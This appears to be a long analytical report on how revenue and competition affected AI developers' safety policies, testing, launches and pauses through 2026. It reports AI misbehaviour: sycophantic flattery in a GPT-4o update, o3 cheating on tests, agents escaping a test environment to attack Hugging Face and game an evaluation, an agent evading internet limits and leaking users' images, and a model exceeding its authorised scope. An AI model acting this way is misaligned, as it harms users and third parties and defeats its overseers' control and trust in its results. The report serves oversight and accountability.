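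The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, treats it as reached if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also reached if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

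To "double" the rate of progress here means to fit two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity might produce much less than that, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

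Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible. If Anthropic waited for a finished model to demonstrate the acceleration, it would be acting after the research that caused it, so a rule that takes expectations into account is more cautious.

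The measures that follow from meeting the threshold are less demanding. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including those from its own staff and models. It also plans security research, systematic checks for dangerous goals in its models, and more reports with outside review. None of these measures requires it to stop training or releasing models.

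The appendix on competitors doesn't require Anthropic to stop either, as far as outsiders can tell. A "highly capable" model is defined as one that crosses the same threshold for automated research, so part of the condition for a delay may be nearly met. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the competitors that will are careful. It can therefore tell investors that it has reached the threshold without committing itself to a delay.

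It is unclear whether the pre-2026 policy would have stopped it. The old rule applied to the abilities of a particular model, and Anthropic's November decision concerned models it hadn't built yet. The rule would probably have applied once Anthropic built one of them.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic's claims about this threshold more closely than any other outsider on record. Anthropic gave it a private version of its August 2026 risk report and other internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

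Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in the public report. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Both statements are true, but readers of the public version couldn't have known whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean roughly a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. No one can measure AI progress that finely, so whoever makes the estimate effectively decides whether the company has crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

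METR's review covered only one part of one company's report, at the company's invitation, and gave no overall grade that could rank Anthropic against its competitors. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from what METR published, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

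McCandlish's safety reason is good if methods leak as easily as Arbel and Tokson believe. It also coincides with the company's commercial interest, and readers who can't see the redacted passages can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided each redaction. Competition can weaken a safety practice in this way even if nobody changes the policy.

Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance after the first year and reported four shortfalls, including the late tests and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none had posed more than minimal risk. About once a year it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, which doesn't cover whether the results were safe. A company that drops a difficult commitment will find it easier to comply with the rest, so its compliance record can improve as its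 policy gets weaker. Grading only the policy's text, however, gives a company credit for promises it may never keep.

### Which practices lasted

Sorting the revisions by who benefits from a practice, and how much time it takes, gives a fairly consistent pattern for the two companies.

| Group | Kept or strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Practices that serve paying customers | Largely outside both frameworks, which deal with severe or catastrophic harm | None found in the revisions |
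| Practices that protect outsiders | Both: safeguards before releasing a dangerous model, and published reports. Anthropic: outside review of its risk reports | OpenAI: mandatory testing for disinformation. Anthropic: security against sophisticated insiders |
| Practices that delay revenue | OpenAI: safeguards during development for Critical models | Anthropic: the unconditional pause, and full testing every three months. OpenAI: fixed requirements when a rival releases without safeguards |

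Both companies now publish more than they used to and have given themselves more room to continue development. The revenue-pressure account predicts this pattern, since reports take staff time and can be embarrassing but rarely delay a sale. However, this is evidence from only two companies. The practices that delay revenue also depend most on safeguards nobody has invented, so commitments to those practices would have been difficult to keep even without competitors.

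### Money or rivals?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think version 3.0 of the policy broke the company's commitments. Some of them now give no weight to any developer's safety promises, and expect Anthropic to do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

The company followed its own published procedure when it revised its promise, and it had never claimed that the policy was final. In earlier versions, it had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. But a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing becomes expensive, so outsiders can't rely much on one that the company can withdraw shortly before then.

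The timing of version 3.0 looks bad for Anthropic, but it doesn't show what motivated the change. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which had new thresholds and no unconditional pause. A company that cared mainly about revenue would have done this, but so would one that sincerely feared careless rivals and hadn't thought hard about a pause until it became a real possibility.

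The commitments that Anthropic kept are more informative. It still promises to wait when it is clearly ahead, even though a delay would then reduce its sales without giving anyone else the lead. A company protecting only its revenue would have dropped that promise too. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but only weakly, because the promise won't reduce its sales if that situation never arises.

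One objection to Anthropic's explanation is that the danger it described called for an exception to the pause rule rather than its removal. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and suspended it, with a public explanation, whenever a less careful rival was close behind. OpenAI's clause works roughly this way. For a long pause, Anthropic could fairly answer that the exception would have applied almost all the time, and that admitting this was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to suspend.

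The argument against pausing alone is much less convincing when the pause is short. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so an American developer that waits six weeks gives up at most a quarter of that lead. Another American company could get ahead during the wait, but that supports the argument only if the company is less careful. The frameworks don't show this, and OpenAI's default rules are in some respects stricter than Anthropic's. The main weakness of Anthropic's old policy was that it could require a pause of any length. Anthropic could have fixed this by promising a minimum delay, such as eight weeks, each time it crossed a threshold. It would have known how much time it was committing to lose, and would have put little of its lead at risk.

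In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how competition can also raise standards, in a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, and scarce researchers probably have more influence over a developer than most customers do. But the evidence is his own recollection, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it.

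The same influence can work in the other direction. If the developer best known for caution can't promise to pause, its competitors can reasonably ask why they should. Nathan Calvin, who criticised Anthropic over a draft bill it had shared with Congress, listed version 3.0 among the company's retreats. He also listed a separate compliance framework that sets no binding rules for internal deployment, and a remark from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets this list beside Amodei's reply, which named choices that cost the company money, such as very strict filtering of biology questions. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of these choices. Amodei says the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading,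 which is hard to reconcile with the remark about second place.

In November 2026, Anthropic went beyond its policy in one respect by delaying the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. The appendix on competitors did not clearly require the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. A company can evidently delay training without a written commitment, and a written commitment does not guarantee a delay because the company can withdraw it first.

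Any assessment of the delay also has to account for how fast the company was already moving. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In an interview quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Amodei compared the choice of pace to driving. He said AI's help with research would let a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour go 200, and Anthropic had decided on something like 90. The numbers are only illustrative, but the speed he said Anthropic chose is still 50% faster than the original.

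Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince the company of that. Under the old policy, a model's test results and the state of the safeguards would have triggered Anthropic to pause.

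## Products released under commercial pressure

A safety policy has an effect only when managers apply it to a particular launch, often after the launch date has been set. Reporters and former employees have described several launches in which a commercial aim seems to have taken priority over a safety check. In one case, the developer published its own account of what went wrong.

Pressure to release early leaves less time to test a product and publish the results. Pressure to maximise use can do damage even without a rush, because it affects what a developer trains its product to do and which version managers prefer. An extra month of testing would help with the rush to release, but it would help much less if the company then chose whichever version brought people back most often.

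### Bing and the first GPT-4o

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a rival called Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was open about competing with Google, telling The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, made threats in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and ten days after the launch it capped conversations at five turns.

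The cap suggests that a simple safeguard was available from the start. It doesn't show whether Microsoft skipped testing long conversations or tested them and missed the problem, so the evidence that rushing caused the failure is circumstantial.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be accurate, since a team can complete every required test in a stressful week. But a fixed launch date makes it harder to act on a bad result. If testers find a problem on the fifth day, the team has to fix it in two days or ask senior managers to cancel an event.

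Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned the week GPT-4o launched. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and didn't dispute the substance of the criticism. Leike was senior enough to see how OpenAI divided its resources, but his team worked on longer-term problems, so his account is weaker evidence of how the company tested GPT-4o. He also joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks of resigning.

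### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its new reasoning model, o3. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and others at outside testing groups. They attributed the change to competition. One current tester told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* took the report as support for Leike's complaint the year before.

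Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI credited automated testing with much of the time saved. Automation could explain a very large reduction. For example, if testers check a model for 40 known dangers one after another, and each check takes three days by hand, the whole set takes 120 days. If software does each check in an hour, the set takes less than two days, with no loss of thoroughness.

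Automated testing only works for dangers that somebody already knows to look for. According to TechBriefly's account of the newspaper's report, some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only two months into testing. People have to explore a new model before anyone can write an automated test for what they find, and software speeds up that exploration much less. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair to OpenAI, which said at the time that it had spent six months adjusting the model as well as probing it.

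Two of the complaints concern the quality of the tests, so faster tools don't resolve them. To find out the worst a model can do, testers sometimes train it further on specialised material, such as virology, and then measure how much it could help with a weapon. This needs custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that the company kept developing. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the models it released, but a tester who sees only the checkpoint can't verify this.

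Outside evaluators' statements are consistent with the report but don't quite confirm it. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR, which wrote that it evaluated o3 before release in "a relatively short time" and with simple tools. TechCrunch initially took this to mean that METR had less time than it had for o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, but later corrected the claim, as All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* records. So METR had little time, but its statement isn't evidence that OpenAI had given it more before.

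METR found that o3 tended to cheat on its tests to score higher, and warned that its methods could miss other kinds of hostile behaviour. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the "High" level in every category that its framework tracked, so the framework didn't require stronger safeguards. Nobody has shown that longer testing would have changed that judgement. The argument for longer testing is that a short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to falsely indicate one.

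### A safety report three weeks late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The release did not include a model card, the document in which a developer summarises how it built and tested a model. Google had promised at the White House in 2023, and again at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

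A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that the report was on its way. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch in an interview that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI also says that anyone could use the model free of charge from the first day. If a company can call a model experimental while offering it to the public, it can delay its reporting duties for as long as it keeps the label.

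In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, offered two explanations for Google's delay in publishing its safety report. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or finished them and adopted a policy of waiting to publish. Commercial haste would have weakened the testing itself in the first case, but only the public's ability to check it in the second. Google's statements support the second explanation, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the whole model family was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June.

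If the tests were complete on 25 March, however, Google already had what it needed to write the six-page report, and waiting for it would have delayed the launch by days. The company seems to have been unwilling to accept even that delay to keep a public promise. Unlike most safety reports, one that has to be ready on launch day can delay sales.

In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders test its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google had told Time magazine that it gave the institute the model only after releasing it. Both statements can be true, though testers who receive a model after its release can't influence the decision to release it.

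No employee or document has shown that Google's managers considered the competition when deciding when to publish the model card. Critics infer that they did from the timing and from similar lapses at other companies. OpenAI published its report on its research tool Deep Research weeks after release, and published none for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google has since done better on at least one important launch. The Gemini 3 Pro card on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, which suggests that the card was ready in time.

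### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it praised everything. One user jokingly pitched a café serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

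This is the best-documented case because the developer explained its decision and Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model became sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree with users. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added another signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

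An example with invented scores shows how adding user ratings to a model's training signals can go wrong, even if the addition seems reasonable. When someone shows the model a weak business plan, a frank answer gets 8 out of 10 from the original signals and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up four tenths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, because the original signals now count for too little to offset users' preference for flattery. In a similar early assessment, OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

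The company still had several chances to catch the problem. Its engineers had made many versions of the update, and employees called the favourite HH.

| Check | What it examined | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best versions, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy |
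| Hands-on testing | Whether the model's behaviour seems right to experienced staff | Some testers thought that it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small group of users tries the new version | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

Only the hands-on testers raised a concern, and they had no measurement to weigh against the other results. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision.

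OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which ran those tests, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said the team had also set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal record. In that case, the managers who made the decision may have seen a much milder warning than the testers thought they had given.

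OpenAI presents the episode as a technical error followed by a misjudgement, and nobody has produced evidence that managers knowingly accepted harm to users in return for growth. The commercial motive operated through the choice of metrics. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, which some colleagues thought odd. By April 2025 the share of people returning each day or week had become an important metric. A good A/B result was therefore evidence both that the model was better and that the business would grow. Managers who cared only about quality would have seen it as a reason to launch, as would managers who cared only about growth, so we can't infer from the decision which motive prevailed.

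Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, defended the metric by saying that people return to a useful chatbot. Usefulness usually explains why someone comes back for help with a spreadsheet, but it much less clearly explains why someone returns for hours every night to be told they have discovered a new branch of mathematics.

The case also complicates the idea that companies will adopt the safety practices that serve paying customers. Flattery harms the person using the product, which gives customers a reason to reject it, and they did reject HH within two days. But users in the trial had preferred it, and many people seem to like flattery as long as it isn't ridiculous. Customers can pay for safety only if they recognise the danger, and in this case they were rating it favourably.

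### What OpenAI changed, and what it kept measuring

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account, a few days later, contained firmer commitments. OpenAI would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results looked good;
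- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first commitment would have stopped HH if the people in charge had taken the testers' unease seriously, but it does not change the metric that made the launch attractive. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was common across the industry and that fixing it fully would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Some of the fault therefore lies in training models on human approval, which a non-profit laboratory might do too. Commercial pressure better explains how long such a fault lasts. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI still had no such test in its launch process three years later.

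Withdrawing HH didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI went back to a March version that employees called GG, and Altman's public admission that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic covered GG as well. OpenAI kept GG as the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions and the company did not want to lose those gains.

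Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. Cause is also unclear in a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, heavy use is poor evidence that a product is good for its users.

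GPT-5 was less flattering and better at recognising distress, and outside psychiatrists agreed that it was safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

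OpenAI set its staff this target for use six months after publishing its own account of the danger of optimising for use. The memo doesn't prove that the company meant to bring flattery back, because a company can also reach such a target by making its product more useful. In the month of the memo, OpenAI said that customers would be able to choose a friendlier personality and that it would let adults have erotic conversations. In 2021 it had banned developers from offering adult content after a dispute over Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Some of the harm from chatbots that keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", said Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI during that dispute.

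### Grok and the people in the photographs

The people HH flattered had chosen to use ChatGPT, but a chatbot can also harm people who don't use it. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs without their consent. Some of the pictures showed children. The International AI Safety Report uses this case as its example of an externality.

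xAI had marketed Grok partly on its willingness to do what other chatbots refuse, and its image generator had a "spicy" setting. The missing safety step was a filter to stop Grok from sexualising pictures of real people. Musk's first public response put the responsibility on users, who he said would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded illegal material. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. About a week later it said that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing.

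Requiring payment makes abusers easier to identify, but it also meant that X was selling the ability to make such pictures. The broader restriction came only after Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own investigation later in January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in early February as part of a wider inquiry. Since xAI could announce the restriction within weeks, the lack of a filter probably reflected the company's priorities rather than a technical obstacle.

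There is less evidence about xAI's priorities than about OpenAI's. Scripps News noted that Grok had produced explicit and antisemitic material shortly after product updates, which is consistent with a company releasing products first and fixing them later. But no group of employees has described the discussions inside xAI, so outsiders don't know whether anyone there proposed a filter and was overruled. A trial like the one OpenAI ran for HH would not have revealed the problem, because it would have included the people making the pictures, who would have rated the feature highly, but not the people shown in them.

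### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI had an incentive to maximise use years before it had an advertising business. In October 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated advertisements and considered them a "last resort". He said they misaligned the incentives of users and the company serving them, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers.

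Advertising gives OpenAI a direct reason to want free users to talk for longer. Before, it wanted subscribers to stay and free users to subscribe, but it had no direct reason to want longer conversations from either group. Suppose an answer costs OpenAI 0.2 cents in computing, and an advertisement beneath it earns 0.5 cents on average (both figures are invented). An extra question from a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the company 0.2 cents, while one from a free user who sees the advertisement earns it a net 0.3 cents.

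Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned that week. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she wrote that she did not think advertisements were immoral, and that they could keep powerful tools available to people who can't pay for them. She expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's rules, but she worried that the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as she thought Facebook had done. She argued that because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands.

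OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment. Its closest published answer is a set of principles from the month before, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not show ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health during the test. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

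OpenAI could keep that last promise, about time, and still pursue the target in the Code Orange memo, because someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day counts as a daily active user just as much as someone who stays for three hours. Hitzig thought that the pursuit of daily users might already be eroding the company's principles, but she relied on published reports for this, so her essay does not independently confirm what Hill and Valentino-DeVries found. Her direct experience is stronger evidence about pricing and the kind of questions that OpenAI had stopped asking.

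Hitzig's prediction has so far been neither confirmed nor refuted. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the advertising trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and by August it had extended advertising to several more countries (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). But her prediction was about later versions, after the company had come to depend on the money. The trust measures are also OpenAI's own, and users can be content with a product that is bad for them, as the trial of HH showed.

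She proposed changing the incentive instead of relying on promises. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge that subsidises free access, or an independent board could have binding authority over which conversations a company may use for advertising. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has done either.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned at about the same time. He wrote that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values truly governed its actions. Scripps News treated the two departures as signs of the same tension, but Sharma's remark is far less specific than Hitzig's. He could have been describing a launch he thought reckless or the ordinary frustrations of a growing company.

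### The launches that nobody reports

Resignation letters and leaks come mostly from people who lost an argument. An employee who thought a launch went well has little reason to contact a newspaper, which would be unlikely to print the story anyway. Suppose a developer rushes 20 of its 40 launches, and two of the rushed launches and one of the others fail. Rushing doubled the failure rate, but someone who reads only about the three failures can't tell, because they would expect the same split if the company rushed two-thirds of its launches and rushing made no difference.

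GPT-4o is a rare case in which the number of updates is public. OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year before its post-mortem. It withdrew one, and Altman's admission covers at least one more. That is a poor record for changes the company regarded as routine, but five updates to one product are too few to estimate a failure rate for the industry.

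Reporting can also miss failures. HH lasted only a few days because its flattery was absurd enough to share as a joke. GG, which flattered people less obviously, stayed in use for months. Without HH's release, OpenAI might have taken much longer to add a test for sycophancy, and few people outside the company would have known anything was wrong.

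## Models withheld, restricted or delayed

Unlike reports of rushed launches, accounts of delays usually come from the company that ordered the delay, and its chief executive has a strong incentive to call the decision costly and principled. Outsiders cannot check such a claim without knowing when the company would otherwise have released the model, and companies seldom publish that date.

### The first Claude

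Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, the company said it chose to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Its general reason was that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and the essay did not cite a failed test or an accident. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

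Anthropic kept Claude from the public for most of a year. The delay probably put it at a serious commercial disadvantage, because ChatGPT gave OpenAI a large head start with consumers. But Anthropic was a small research company in 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of people. It also had no paying users, which made waiting easier than it would be now.

The delay barely slowed the industry, since OpenAI launched its own chatbot that November. This supports the early steps of the "someone else will" argument, in which one company's restraint has little effect on when a technology becomes available.

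### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, over concerns about the model's skill at exploiting software flaws. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He added that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

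February to June is about four months, but safety work may not account for all of it, because developers always need some time to prepare a finished model for sale. If that preparation would have taken Anthropic six weeks anyway (an invented figure), its caution added about eleven weeks.

Amodei gave no figure for lost sales. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, even though most customers could not buy a Mythos-class model until the last month of the second quarter. Revenue might have grown faster with an earlier release, but the company was growing fast enough on its older models to afford the delay.

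The restriction was meant to let defenders repair some flaws before attackers could use the model to find and exploit them. Constantin notes that by October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Defenders had perhaps only eight months between the first Mythos-class model and a near equivalent that anyone could run without Anthropic's safeguards.

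### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that OpenAI acknowledged two models had escaped a test environment and attacked the site to cheat on an evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

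OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the August measures, and the Associated Press reported the September one.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on its unreleased model, Astra, that did not meet stronger controls | Until the work met them |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
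| August | The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned | Until 28 August |
| September | Other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. Even so, the company began rolling out Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the training pause. A two-week pause in training can delay later models without delaying one that is nearly ready, so the August measures probably cost OpenAI few immediate sales.

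They also failed to prevent further incidents. In September an agent in a training task got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI responded with the broader September pause. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman and Brockman, in an essay published on 30 November, said the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. They also complained that OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

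Webtekno found it unclear whether the September pause had ended. OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost, and the cost is hard for others to estimate without a published end date.

Unlike Anthropic's decision about Mythos, OpenAI's steps followed accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has to find out why before it carries on, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop some work when the danger is obvious and public, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a worrying test result that nobody outside the company had seen.

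### GPT-6 Astra without its hacking skills

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a separate programme.

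OpenAI therefore withheld one ability and sold the rest. This loses much less revenue than withholding a model, since most people who want help with a spreadsheet or a contract don't notice that the model won't break into a network. Honest security professionals lose out because they would have used that ability in their work.

Demand for the restricted model exceeded what OpenAI could supply. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. OpenAI would therefore have had trouble that month handling all the business its cyber restrictions may have turned away.

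This kind of restriction can fail because the model still has the ability. A filter has to recognise every harmful request, including those disguised or split into innocent-looking parts, because an attacker needs to get past it only once. Anthropic's four months with Mythos gave it time to build such filters before relying on them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

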